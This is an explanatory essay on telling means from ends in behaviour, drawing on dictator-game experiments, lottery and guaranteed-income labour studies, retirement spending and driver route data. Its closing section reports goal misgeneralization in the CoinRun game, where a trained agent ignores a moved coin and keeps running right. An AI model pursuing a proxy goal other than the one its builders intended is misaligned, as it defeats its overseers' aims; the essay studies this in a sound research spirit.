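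Amin and Singh's greedy rule counts every environment as one experiment, regardless of how the change affects the person being observed. An observer of real people would have to consider those effects. The woman's neighbors could lock her office to see whether she still goes to the park, but this might cost her a day's pay. They could instead offer her a lift to work, which she can refuse without losing anything. Adding an option is usually less harmful than taking one away, though she might accept the lift only to be polite.

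Testing people can also change them. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays the same during the test, but they acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car keeps nudging into their lane, in which case the car would be measuring behavior it had partly caused. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found in simulations that probing worked better than passive learning. It also assumes that the human doesn't adapt, and suggests relaxing this assumption in future work. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that cars that talk to their drivers help shape the behavior they observe, so findings about drivers may not apply when a car gathers evidence differently.

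The people in the simulator had volunteered, but a driver on a real road has not agreed to an experiment and may never learn of it. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they warn that some may react badly. Asking permission first creates a different problem, because if the woman knows her neighbors want to find out whether she loves the park, she may walk through it to please them, or avoid it because she dislikes being watched. The neighbors could instead ask her to agree to a few small changes during the year, without telling her what will change or when.

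## What do people do when an experiment makes a step unnecessary?

People who volunteer for a laboratory experiment usually don't know exactly what the researchers want to find out. Researchers can therefore remove a step's usual purpose, keep nearly everything else the same, and see who still takes the step. They can also charge for the step and see how much people will pay.

Generosity suits this kind of test because people give for many reasons. In the *dictator game*, one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger, who can't refuse, reward or punish the decision. Dictators give away 20 to 30 percent on average. Some may want the stranger to have the money, while others may give the same amount only because they think the stranger expects it and they don't want to seem selfish.

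### A quiet way out

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let people avoid seeming selfish without sharing any money. Forty students, acting as "dictators", first decided how to divide $10 with a stranger. Before the strangers had heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 to leave. If the dictator accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

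A dictator who wants only money should turn down the offer to leave with $9 and keep all $10 instead. One who wants to help the stranger should also turn it down, because they could stay, keep the same $9 and give the stranger $1. But 11 of the 40 dictators took the offer, including 9 of the 27 who had planned to give something.

The dictators might have left for reasons unrelated to what the stranger thought. They may have felt that leaving freed them from responsibility, preferred having nothing left to decide, or taken the offer as a hint from the experimenters. In a second study, Dana and colleagues therefore added a private version of the game, in which any gift would reach the stranger with a note thanking them for their time and describing the money as an additional payment. All three reasons still applied, but leaving no longer affected what the stranger would know.

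| Version of the game | Planned to give something | Average planned gift | Took $9 and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger learns of the game, first study | 27 of 40 | $2.40 | 11 of 40 |
| Stranger learns of the game, second study | 16 of 21 | $2.67 | 9 of 21 |
| Stranger never learns of the game | 13 of 24 | $1.79 | 1 of 24 |

Almost nobody paid to leave the private game, so most of those who left the ordinary one were probably avoiding the stranger's expectations. The 21 dictators in the ordinary version of the second study had planned to give away about $56 in total, but after some of them left, the strangers received about $28.

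More than half of the dictators in the private game still gave something, even though the stranger had no expectations of them. Their average gift was 88 cents smaller than in the ordinary version, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance. The dictators who gave privately may have wanted the stranger to have the money, or they may have wanted to think of themselves as generous.

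Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for a dictator who cares about expectations:

U = X − m − α|l − m|

Here X is the money the dictator starts with, m is the gift, and l is the gift the dictator thinks the stranger expects. The number α measures how much it bothers the dictator to give an amount other than l. Suppose the stranger expects $5. A dictator with an α of 1.5 gives $5, for a result of 5. One with an α of 0.5 gives nothing, but feeling bad about it lowers the result from 10 to 7.5. Both would be better off taking $9 and leaving, because a stranger who doesn't know about the game doesn't expect a gift. This fits the finding that the size of the planned gift was almost unrelated to whether a dictator left.

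The offer works like the counterfactual test, since it guarantees that the stranger won't be disappointed whether or not the dictator gives. It shows that some people gave to avoid disappointing the stranger, but not why they wanted to avoid it. They may care about meeting other people's expectations for its own sake, as Dana and colleagues propose, or they may only want to escape feeling guilty.

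An older experiment found similar behavior outside the laboratory. In 1973, Samuel Gaertner had a caller with an African American accent phone white liberals and conservatives. The caller pretended to have dialed the wrong number with his last dime and asked them to phone a tow truck. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

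### Choosing not to look

Dictators in the private game could hide the situation from the stranger, but they still knew what their choice would do. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber let dictators avoid knowing the effects of their choice. These dictators chose between two options without at first knowing which of two sets of payments applied.

| Option | Dictator gets | Other person gets, if their interests conflict | Other person gets, if their interests agree |
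|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Each set was equally likely, and a dictator could find out which one applied by clicking a button. In a comparison group who knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more. Among dictators who had to click to learn of the conflict, only 37 percent chose B.

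The payments were identical for both groups, and looking cost nothing. Grossman and Hua (2025) note in *Willful ignorance in social decisions* that 44 percent of the dictators who could click a button to look did not click it. When interests did conflict, everyone who hadn't looked took the $6.

A dictator who wants the other person to do well has a reason to look. Suppose she values each dollar the other person gets at 50 cents. If she doesn't look, she expects the other person to get $3 on average whichever option she picks. Option A is worth $6 + $1.50 = $7.50 to her and B is worth $6.50, so she takes A. If she looks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and get $5 + $2.50 = $7.50 of value, or choose A when they agree and get $6 + $2.50 = $8.50. The average is $8, so looking is worth 50 cents to her. If she notices the button and still doesn't click it, not knowing must be worth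 at least 50 cents to her.

One explanation is that she wants to think of herself as fair. If she knows about the conflict, she has to give up $1 to keep that view of herself, but if she doesn't know, she can take the $6 and tell herself that the other person may have done well too.

Dictators might also have skipped the button because clicking was a nuisance, because it delayed their payment, or because people tend to judge doing nothing less harshly than doing harm. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these reasons by having each dictator open one of two folders, one showing the other person's payments and one hiding them. They also made the choices anonymous to the experimenters. When interests conflicted, 78 percent of dictators who knew about the conflict from the start chose B, compared with 22 percent of those who had a choice of folders. Only 27 of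 the 54 students were dictators, so these percentages are rough.

Some of Larson and Capra's dictators looked, saw that their interests conflicted with the other person's, and took the $6 anyway. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators may have felt less guilty because the other person couldn't be sure they had looked. So concern for how they appeared to others, as well as self-image, may explain some of the selfish choices.

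### Excuses, indifference and missed buttons

Later studies have mostly confirmed that people avoid this kind of information. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent chose not to find out the consequences of their decisions. Letting people avoid the information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, gives the rates of altruistic choice as 55 percent when people knew the consequences and 39 percent when they could avoid knowing.

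The researchers conclude that people avoid information at least partly to protect themselves from their own judgment, because two other explanations cannot by themselves account for the drop from 55 to 39 percent. Selfish people who didn't bother to look would have taken the larger payment anyway, so their ignorance would have changed nothing. If the drop had come only from people missing the button at random, those who looked would have been no more generous than those who had the information from the start, but they were seven percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option.

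But selfish indifference and missed buttons together could produce the same pattern, even if nobody wants an excuse. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, 55 would choose the altruistic option if they knew the consequences and 45 would not. Among the 45, 24 don't look because they don't care about the answer. Among the 55, 16 would have liked to know but miss the button, and they reasonably take the larger payment. Then 40 people don't look and 39 make the altruistic choice, as in the real data. The people who look are also more generous than average, since 39 of those 60, or 65 percent, choose the altruistic option.

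Grossman and Hua's review partly supports this alternative, reporting that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these experiments. Small changes to the screen can have a large effect. In one of Grossman's own experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. Having to choose ignorance openly may make ignorance a worse excuse, but it also makes the choice harder to miss.

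Grossman and Hua found that across 14 published studies of the original game, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44 percent. Several other studies, including one in Norway and one in which participants could donate to charity, found no effect. So the figure of 40 or 44 percent describes these experiments as a group, not how often people avoid unwelcome facts in general.

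In a few experiments, some participants had the opposite motive for ignorance. They avoided learning about payments so that they would not be tempted away from a generous choice. Grossman and Hua consider this behavior rare, and it often disappeared after slight changes to the experiment.

### Information that can no longer change anything

A better test of the excuse explanation is to let people look after they have chosen, when the information can't affect what they do. If dictators miss the button before choosing because they are inattentive, many should also miss it afterward. If they are indifferent to the other person, they should not care about the answer at either time. But if they avoid the information because it would make them feel obliged to give up $1, they no longer have that reason once they have chosen.

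Many people who would not look before choosing look afterward. Some even pay to stay ignorant beforehand, which inattention can't explain. More generally, Grossman and Hua say that people often seek out information when it doesn't add to their moral obligations.

Looking afterward also shows that people want some information for reasons other than its use in the decision at hand. In the example above, looking before the choice was worth 50 cents to the dictator because it could lead her to pick a better option. Once she has chosen, both people's payments are fixed, so the same information has no instrumental value for that choice. If she still looks, she may be curious or hope to learn that the other person did well.

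An experimenter could measure the strength of this wish by replacing the free button with an envelope that holds the answer, and charging the dictator to open it after she has chosen. If she would pay up to 20 cents, the answer is worth 20 cents to her beyond its use in the game. She might still have a use for it outside the game, such as making things up to the other person later. The experimenter could make this less likely by keeping the two people anonymous and making sure they never met again.

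The same price can be negative. Suppose another dictator with the same preferences would pay up to 30 cents to keep the answer hidden before she chooses. The information could improve her decision by 50 cents, so avoiding the discomfort of knowing must be worth 80 cents to her. An experimenter who looked only at what she would pay would underestimate how much she dislikes knowing.

### Paying to decide for oneself

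The right to make a decision is useful to someone who expects to choose well or whose interests differ from other people's. People may want to decide for themselves even when this brings them no better result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this extra value in an experiment with Swiss participants. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan.

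In one game, two people, a principal and an agent, prefer different risky projects. The principal can keep the right to decide or hand it to the agent. Whoever decides picks a project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. That person also pays for the effort, which in one version costs 0.01 times the square of the effort level. The principal gets 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's preferred project succeeds, and 100 if the chosen project fails.

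If the principal keeps control, an effort level of 60 gives her the highest average payoff. That effort costs her 36 points, so she gets 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points on average. If she hands over control, she pays nothing for effort, but the agent will presumably pick his own preferred project. If the agent's effort level is then 40, she also averages 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points.

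The principal doesn't know how much effort the agent plans to make. She states the lowest effort at which she would let him decide, and he gets control only if his planned effort is at least that high. If she cares only about her average payoff, she should state 40. Suppose she states 70 instead. At that level, handing over control would give her an average of 0.7 × 190 + 0.3 × 100 = 163 points. If she is indifferent between that and keeping control, control must be worth 163 − 136 = 27 points to her. Ferreira and colleagues calculate that the Swiss participants also valued control at 27 points on average.

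Real principals may dislike risk or care about what the agent gets, so the researchers don't rely on average payoffs. In the second part of the experiment, they turn each principal's earlier answers into two lotteries without telling her. One has the same chances and payoffs as keeping control, and the other has those of handing it over at her stated minimum. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received. The principal then states the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of each lottery.

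A computer draws a payment at random. If it is at least as large as the one she stated, she gets the drawn payment. Otherwise, she plays the lottery. Her answer affects whether she gets the payment but not its size, so she does best by answering honestly.

The lotteries keep the money and the risk but remove the decision. If deciding for herself has no value of its own, the participant should value both lotteries equally, because she was indifferent between the two situations they copy. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, she values the control lottery at 140 points and the delegation lottery at 160, so she was evidently willing to give up 20 points to make the decision herself.

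Ferreira and colleagues analyzed the answers of 274 principals who each played ten versions of the game. On average, the principals valued the delegation lotteries 19 to 42 points (13 to 25 percent) more than the control lotteries, depending on the country and the kind of agent. Overall, 89 percent of participants put a higher average value on the delegation lotteries.

### Why people pay for control

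The principals might have paid because they disliked being subject to another person's decision, because they enjoyed having power over someone, or because they wanted to carry out their own plans. Ferreira and colleagues separated these motives by changing the agent. The agent was a person for some principals and a computer program for others. A third group faced a program that decided on behalf of a person, who received the agent's payoff but made no decisions that counted.

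When people dealt only with a program, any value they still placed on control had to come from a motive that didn't involve another person. Comparing the groups then gave estimates of the other two motives.

| Possible reason for wanting control | Value in France, in points | Value in Japan, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another person's decision | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Having power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
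| Carrying out one's own decision | 36.5 | 40.9 |

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, only the value of carrying out one's own decision was clearly different from zero. This surprised the researchers, and most people would probably also have guessed that control matters because of other people. But Neri and Rommeswinkel found in another experiment that people valued independence from others, and not power or the freedom to choose. The two experiments measured control in different ways, so why people value it may depend on the situation.

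The measured value of carrying out one's own decision is what remains after removing other people, so it may include other things. Stating a minimum effort level is an unfamiliar task, and some principals may have treated it like the opening demand in a negotiation and asked for more than they needed. They would then seem to value control, whether the agent was a person or a program. Ferreira and colleagues had participants answer practice questions first, and their result held up against several other explanations, such as reciprocity. Still, they acknowledge that the experiment is abstract and requires a lot of reasoning from participants.

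### From a yes-or-no test to a price

A single offer shows only whether a step is worth more or less than a certain amount. Dana and colleagues offered dictators $9 to leave, so they learned that leaving unseen was worth more than $1 to some of them, but not how much more. By the formula above, a dictator who planned to keep everything but valued the result at 7.5 would leave for any amount above $7.50. Varying the offer would reveal that point and measure how much the stranger's opinion mattered to that dictator. In the decision-rights experiment, principals do this by stating exact prices.

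The same method can estimate how much of a thing's worth depends on its use. The experimenter finds the most someone would pay for it, first with the use and then with the use removed. The second price measures the worth that the use doesn't explain, and the difference between the two prices estimates the instrumental part.

Suppose an angler would pay $60 for a day's fishing if he can keep his catch. The owner of the river then requires anglers to put their fish back, but this man will get the same amount of equally good fish delivered to his home whether or not he goes fishing. If he would now pay $20 for the day, we estimate that $40 of the original $60 was for the fish. The remaining $20 may be for the fishing itself, or for something else the owner hasn't removed, such as time with friends.

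This calculation assumes that the value of the fish and the value of the day can be added together. But the angler may particularly enjoy eating a fish he caught himself. The owner can check by finding out how much the angler would pay for the same fish in a shop.

| What the angler can have | The most he would pay |
|---|---|
| A day's fishing and his own catch | $60 |
| A day's fishing without the catch, with the same fish at home either way | $20 |
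| The same fish from a shop, without the fishing | $30 |

The day and the fish are worth $20 + $30 = $50 separately, so he would pay an extra $10 to have caught his own dinner. Removing the use first makes that $10 look instrumental, because it disappears along with the catch. Starting from the shop price makes it look like part of the pleasure of fishing. The instrumental share is therefore two-thirds ($40 of $60) by the first method and half ($30 of $60) by the second. Neither is more correct, because the $10 depends on both the use and the enjoyment.

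Use and enjoyment can also interfere with each other. If the angler had to catch his family's dinner, worrying about it might spoil the day, and he might pay only $45 for the fishing and the catch together. Removing the use would then lower the price he would pay by only $25, although the fish are worth $30 to him, because the day would be more pleasant without the worry. Comparing only the two prices would therefore underestimate how much he wants the fish.

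## Does everyday human behavior supply enough variation?

People's circumstances also change outside laboratory experiments. They move house, lose jobs, inherit money and retire, and records of what they do before and after might show which of their actions were ends in themselves. Lottery wins are probably the best case, because winners are picked at random and a win reduces the need to earn while changing little else in their lives at that moment.

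In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. People who buy more tickets win more often, and they may also feel differently about their jobs, so the researchers compared only players who had the same chance of winning. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month.

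Lottery winners' earnings fell almost immediately, by about 1.1 percent of the prize per year, and stayed lower for more than ten years. In the United States, *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to compare about 90,000 winners with people who won later. It found that winners' earnings fell by about $2.30 a year for every $100 won.

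*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did not rely on lottery players. It followed 3,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the others received $50 a month.

| Who received money | How much | Change in yearly earnings | Change in share working | Change in weekly hours |
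|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery winners | $140,000 | −$1,500 | −2.0 points | −1.3 |
| American lottery winners | $100,000 | −$2,300 | −3.7 points | Not in tax records |
| Americans in the trial | $1,000 a month for three years | −$1,800 | −4.1 points | −1 to −2 |

(The lottery rows scale the average response to a round sum. The earnings figure for the trial covers all of a person's income apart from the payments.)

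In all three studies, people who received money worked somewhat less. By contrast, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reports that payments in 30 other randomized American pilots raised the share of people working by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those pilots gave payments to at least 500 people, and several of the trials that Vivalt and colleagues review paid much less or ended much sooner than their own.

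### What a partial fall in work leaves open

Swedish lottery winners who won $140,000 cut their working hours by about 4 percent on average. This figure does not measure the share of work that is a means to money, so the other 96 percent is not necessarily work that people want for its own sake.

One reason is that the winners still needed money. The prize was worth about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, and Cesarini and colleagues estimate that it raised the average winner's lifetime wealth by only 21 percent. The typical American prize was smaller, about $44,000 after tax. People in the guaranteed-income trial knew the payments would stop after three years, so keeping a job was still useful to them.

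A modest prize also affects only the hours a person was least willing to work. Suppose Anna and Ben each earn $20 an hour and work each week until another hour isn't worth the pay. The burden of an hour is the least they would accept for working it, after allowing for any pleasure they take in the work. Anna's burden rises by 50 cents with each hour, so it is $5 for her 10th hour and $20 for her 40th. Ben's burden matches Anna's from the 30th hour up. Below that, it falls by $1.50 with each earlier hour and reaches zero at the 20th, so he would work 20 hours a week for nothing.

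| Value of an extra dollar after the win | Anna's weekly hours | Ben's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 40 | 40 |
| 10 percent lower | 36 | 36 |
| 25 percent lower | 30 | 30 |
| Zero | 0 | 20 |

Anna works only for money and Ben does not, but they respond identically to any prize that lowers the value of an extra dollar by 25 percent or less.

Even the last row measures only the balance between pleasure and burden. If Ben stopped working completely after an enormous win, he might still like his job, just less than a free afternoon.

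The same difficulty affects the model that Cesarini and colleagues fitted to their results. In the model, people choose their spending C and their yearly working hours h to get the most from

β log(C − γ₁) + (1 − β) log(γ₂ − h)

added up over their lives, with later years discounted. Here γ₁ is the least a person can live on, γ₂ is the most hours anyone can work (1,880 a year), and β is the weight on spending. Working hours appear only in the second term, where each extra hour makes the person worse off. With β at about 0.87, the model matches the winners' behavior fairly well. But this doesn't show that people work only for money. The model is fitted mostly to people whose hours changed a little, and in that range a model of Ben would fit just as well as a model of Anna.

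We should learn more from very large prizes, because they come closer to the last row of the table. Golosov and colleagues found that people who won more than $1 million cut their yearly earnings by less than $1 per $100 won, compared with more than $5.50 for those who won less than $300,000. Earnings can't be cut below zero, so the smaller figure doesn't show that the bigger winners love their work. Someone who earned $35,000 a year and quit after winning $5 million would have cut their earnings by only 70 cents per $100.

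Low earners were more likely than high earners to stop working altogether. For each $100,000 won, the share of winners with jobs fell by 5.2 percentage points in the poorest quarter and 2.3 in the richest. High earners may have more enjoyable jobs, but they also give up more pay by quitting, so this difference doesn't measure how much either group likes work.

The Swedish winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry, as they might have done if they wanted pleasant work and no longer needed as much pay. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement among the people who received $1,000 a month. They used most of the time they gained for leisure. They seem to have preferred less work to better work, although finding a better job may take longer than three years.

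### Retired people who spend less on food

People spend much less on food after they retire. Using food diaries, Aguiar and Hurst (2005) found in *Consumption versus Expenditure* that retired people ate as much and as well as others, but spent far more time shopping and cooking. An observer who had only their shopping receipts might think they had lost interest in eating or run out of money.

Suppose the ingredients for a dinner cost $6 and take an hour to cook, while an equally good ready-made dinner costs $16. A woman who values an hour of her time at $15 buys the ready-made one, because cooking would cost her $6 + $15 = $21. Once she retires, she values an hour at $5, so cooking costs her $11, and she cooks, spending $10 less on an equally good dinner.

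The change in her circumstances shows that spending $16 was a means of getting dinner, not a final goal, since she stopped when she had a cheaper way. It doesn't show whether she also enjoys cooking, because she would cook whether or not she enjoyed it.

It is less certain that retired people eat as well as before. *Changes in Nutrient Intake at Retirement* (Stephens and Toohey, 2025) found that people take in fewer calories and nutrients after they retire, both in surveys covering 40 years and in data that follow the same people over time. *Households' joint consumption spending and home production responses to retirement* finds that cooking and other work at home make up for only part of the fall in spending. If retired people eat less, some of the fall in spending may reflect a smaller appetite, poorer health or a lack of money, and receipts alone can't show how much.

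Other kinds of spending give a clearer result. In a review of the research, Hurst reports that average spending falls at retirement only for food and work-related expenses, while nearly everything else stays the same or rises. If people stop buying train tickets to the office when they retire, they were probably buying them to get to work rather than because they enjoyed the ride.

### A hundred million car trips

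Most people retire only once, but drivers face a new setting whenever they go somewhere new. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a method for inferring drivers' preferences from 110 million trips. The method learns a penalty for each stretch of road, based on travel time, road type, surface and other features. These penalties are the same whatever the destination, and the trip ends when the driver arrives.

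The variety of destinations makes it much easier to learn how much drivers like or dislike each road. When a road is one of several ways to many places, an observer can see whether drivers go out of their way to use it or avoid it.

| Method | Trips on which it predicted the exact route |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with penalties set by hand | 42.8% |
| Costs learned from drivers | 49.6% |

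These figures are for driving worldwide. The learned costs predict better than speed alone, so drivers evidently care about more than speed, or avoid roads for reasons the travel times don't capture.

But the researchers were asking only how people like to get to a place they have already chosen. The trips came from people using the app to navigate, so the destination was already known. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, and did not allow any road to have a positive reward. These choices are sensible for a navigation app, but they exclude anyone who goes for a drive along the coast and comes home. The model could treat a scenic road as less of a burden than a motorway, but not as a reason to make the trip.

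Even unlimited trips to every destination could not reveal potential shaping if the rewards belong to moves between places.

A mistake about the setting can look like a preference. In one example from Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the method accounted for this by giving the road a large bonus. An observer who trusted the map would conclude that the people of Nottingham were unusually fond of this road. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans warn that someone who is wrong about which actions are open to a person, or about what the person knows, will draw strange conclusions about what that person wants. In one of their examples, a man walks to a café that has already closed. To an observer who assumes he knew it was closed, he seems to have wanted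 a walk and not a drink.

### Where ordinary life departs from the theory

The proofs that two settings can be enough assume that the agent wants the same things in both, that the observer knows how the agent chooses and what it would do in every state, and that the settings differ in the right way. Each of these assumptions can fail in records of everyday behavior.

**People choose their own settings.** Suppose half the people in a town love its park and the other half don't care about it. The park lovers buy houses beside it, and the others buy houses on a street that leads straight to the offices. An observer comparing the two groups will see that people with a direct street never walk through the park, and may conclude that the people beside the park walk through it only because they have no direct street. The two groups face different settings because they want different things, so the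 observer can't treat them as one agent with a single reward function.

Retirement has the same problem. According to Hurst, much of the variation in how spending changes at retirement comes from people whose poor health forced them to stop working. Their spending might have changed even if they had kept their jobs. Lotteries avoid this problem because winners are chosen at random, but people still choose whether to play. The American winners were more often single and male than other taxpayers, and people who buy lottery tickets may be more eager than most to leave their jobs.

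**Records often show different people in different settings.** Steinhardt and Evans note that data on many people for a short time are much more common than data on the same people for a long time. They compare this to opinion polls that question new people each week. A 2-point rise in support for a candidate could mean that 2 percent of voters switched to the candidate, or that 6 percent switched to the candidate and 4 percent switched away.

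The guaranteed-income trial leaves a similar doubt, despite its random assignment. The share of people working was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who received $1,000 a month. The money may have led 4.1 percent of them to stay out of work, or it may have led 7.1 percent to stay out while helping another 3 percent take a job, perhaps by paying for a car. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures the average effect on a group, and no one lived through the same three years both with and without the money.

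Averaging across people can also suggest a preference that none of them has. If half the residents always take a new street and half always walk through the park, their combined choices look like those of one person who is indifferent between the two routes. Watching the same residents for a week would reveal the difference, since each would take the same route every day.

Even a married couple may not behave like a single agent. Cesarini and colleagues found that married lottery winners in Sweden cut their yearly earnings by 0.98 kronor for every 100 won, while their spouses cut theirs by only 0.52. If couples pooled their money and decided together, how much each spouse cut back would not depend on which of them had won.

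**Wants change along with circumstances.** People who retire also grow older, and people who move to a new city make new friends. By the time they no longer need an instrumental step, they may want different things. Random assignment doesn't help if the new circumstances change people's tastes, as shop windows on a new street might. *New Research*, a web page of economics abstracts, describes some evidence from a cash-payment study that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society. If their own wish to work grew too, the fall in their working hours would understate how much they had been working for money.

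A short record of behavior can end before the person's plan does, and it doesn't show what they would do in every state. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program built on the assumption that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program with the correct goal could be right every day, but a few small errors elsewhere in its model would make it less accurate than the one with the wrong goal.

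The details of a person's behavior could help reveal their final goal, because people who study for an exam read differently from people who read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but they note that in language modeling, simple models that treated a sentence as a string of words had predicted better than models based on its grammar, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite. A model can therefore predict well without capturing why something happens.

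Online records can also omit what a behavior led to. A website may log a student's reading every evening but not whether it helped her pass the exam or get an internship. The most useful record would show what she did after the university canceled the exam. If she stopped reading that evening, that one day would be better evidence about her goal than the previous 99.

**People don't choose in the way the observer assumes.** In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. They ran two programs on the same behavior. The first assumed that she chooses well apart from random mistakes, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second allowed for her giving extra weight to whatever is unpleasant right now, and it never reached that conclusion.

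**Many steps, like the bridge on the island, are needed in every setting a person meets.** A lottery win makes wages less useful, but the winner still needs sleep, good health and other people's cooperation. Good health is always useful for something, so a longer record of the same person's life would not show whether they also value it for its own sake.

### How economists tell the present from the future

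Economists face the same problem when they study sequences of choices, such as whether to work for another year. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that even with perfect data, an economist can assume any discount factor, any probability distribution for the passing moods that make choices vary, and any payoffs for one option. Some payoffs for the other options will then reproduce the choices exactly.

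The choices therefore can't show whether people care about the future at all. Suppose 80 percent of people of a certain age keep working, so the odds are 4 to 1. An economist who models them as noisy agents with λ at 1 could explain this by assuming that they ignore the future completely and that working is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to them today than not working. The economist could also assume that they dislike working but want a pension. Working this year is worthwhile in itself under the first explanation and an instrumental step under the second.

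To choose between such accounts, economists look for an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable changes what follows from an action but not its immediate payoff. For example, suppose two groups do the same job for the same pay, but working this year adds to next year's pension for one group and has no later effects for the other.

| Group | Odds of working | Logarithm of the odds |
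|---|---|---|
| Working adds to the pension | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Working has no later effects | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |

If people ignored the future, both groups would work equally often, because a day's work is the same for both. The difference of about 0.69 must therefore come from the pension. If the extra pension will be worth 0.77 when it arrives next year, the discount factor is 0.69 / 0.77, or about 0.9. The second group's figure is the immediate value of working, including the wage. To isolate the wage's share, the economist needs a comparison in which the pay differs but the work is the same.

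Cao and colleagues' result about two environments has the same structure. An observer can treat the two as parts of one larger environment, with a label showing which part the agent is in. The label affects where actions lead but not how rewarding they are, so it satisfies an exclusion restriction. A lottery prize nearly satisfies one too. It changes how much a winner needs next month's wages, but presumably not how an hour at work feels, unless colleagues start treating the winner differently.

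An exclusion restriction plays the same role as the assumption that nothing else the agent cares about has changed, and it can fail in the same ways. For example, patient people may seek out employers with good pensions, so the two groups would differ in patience as well as pensions. If several excluded variables imply different discount factors, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Matching estimates don't show that the assumptions are right, because the estimates could all be biased in the same way.

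The Swedish lotteries also give some direct evidence of how people weigh the future. Some winners received a lump sum and others monthly installments over 10 to 50 years. Cesarini and colleagues found that both groups reduced their work by similar amounts, which suggests that the winners were planning ahead. They used a model to estimate a yearly discount rate of 1.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no discounting to about 9 percent a year. Any attempt to separate immediate rewards from later ones has to allow for that range.

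### Which goals everyday records can separate

Everyday records are most informative about steps that people take often and can easily replace. They are better than any laboratory experiment for studying roads and destinations, because no experimenter could arrange 110 million trips. They can also show that people buy some things only because of their jobs, since millions of people stop working while most of their other spending continues.

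These records give a partial answer for paid work. The lotteries and the trial gave money to people at random, and on average those people worked less, so we can be confident that some of them had been working some of their hours only for the pay. But we can't tell how many hours people would work if pay no longer mattered to them. The best evidence would come from spending many years following people who had won very large sums, and recording their hours, jobs and any new unpaid work. Those who kept working would evidently want something besides the wage, but it might be company, status or a sense of purpose.

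Everyday records are least informative about why people value things that are useful for almost everything else, including health, safety, money and the good opinion of others. Someone who values her health only for what it lets her do will see the same doctor and take the same pills as someone who also values it for its own sake. An experimenter can at least remove one use of a thing and ask what someone would still pay for it, but people rarely face that choice in ordinary life. Everyday records also reveal little about wants that people can't act on, such as a fan's wish for his team to win.

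## Does the method work on AI systems?

An experimenter can give identical copies of an AI system settings that differ in only one way, which is impossible with people. None of the copies remembers the other settings. This avoids some of the problems with records of everyday human behavior, such as people choosing their own circumstances or changing their tastes. Experiments on AI systems have been good at showing that a system was not pursuing the goal its builders intended, but less good at showing what goal it was pursuing instead.

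The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to run and jump through levels from left to right, rewarding it only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

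Even an agent that ignores coins will run into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An observer who counted coins without watching where the agent went might have thought it wanted them.

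Moving the coin didn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall that ended every training level or just going right. Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the system that estimates the value of each state gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Anyone relying on those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

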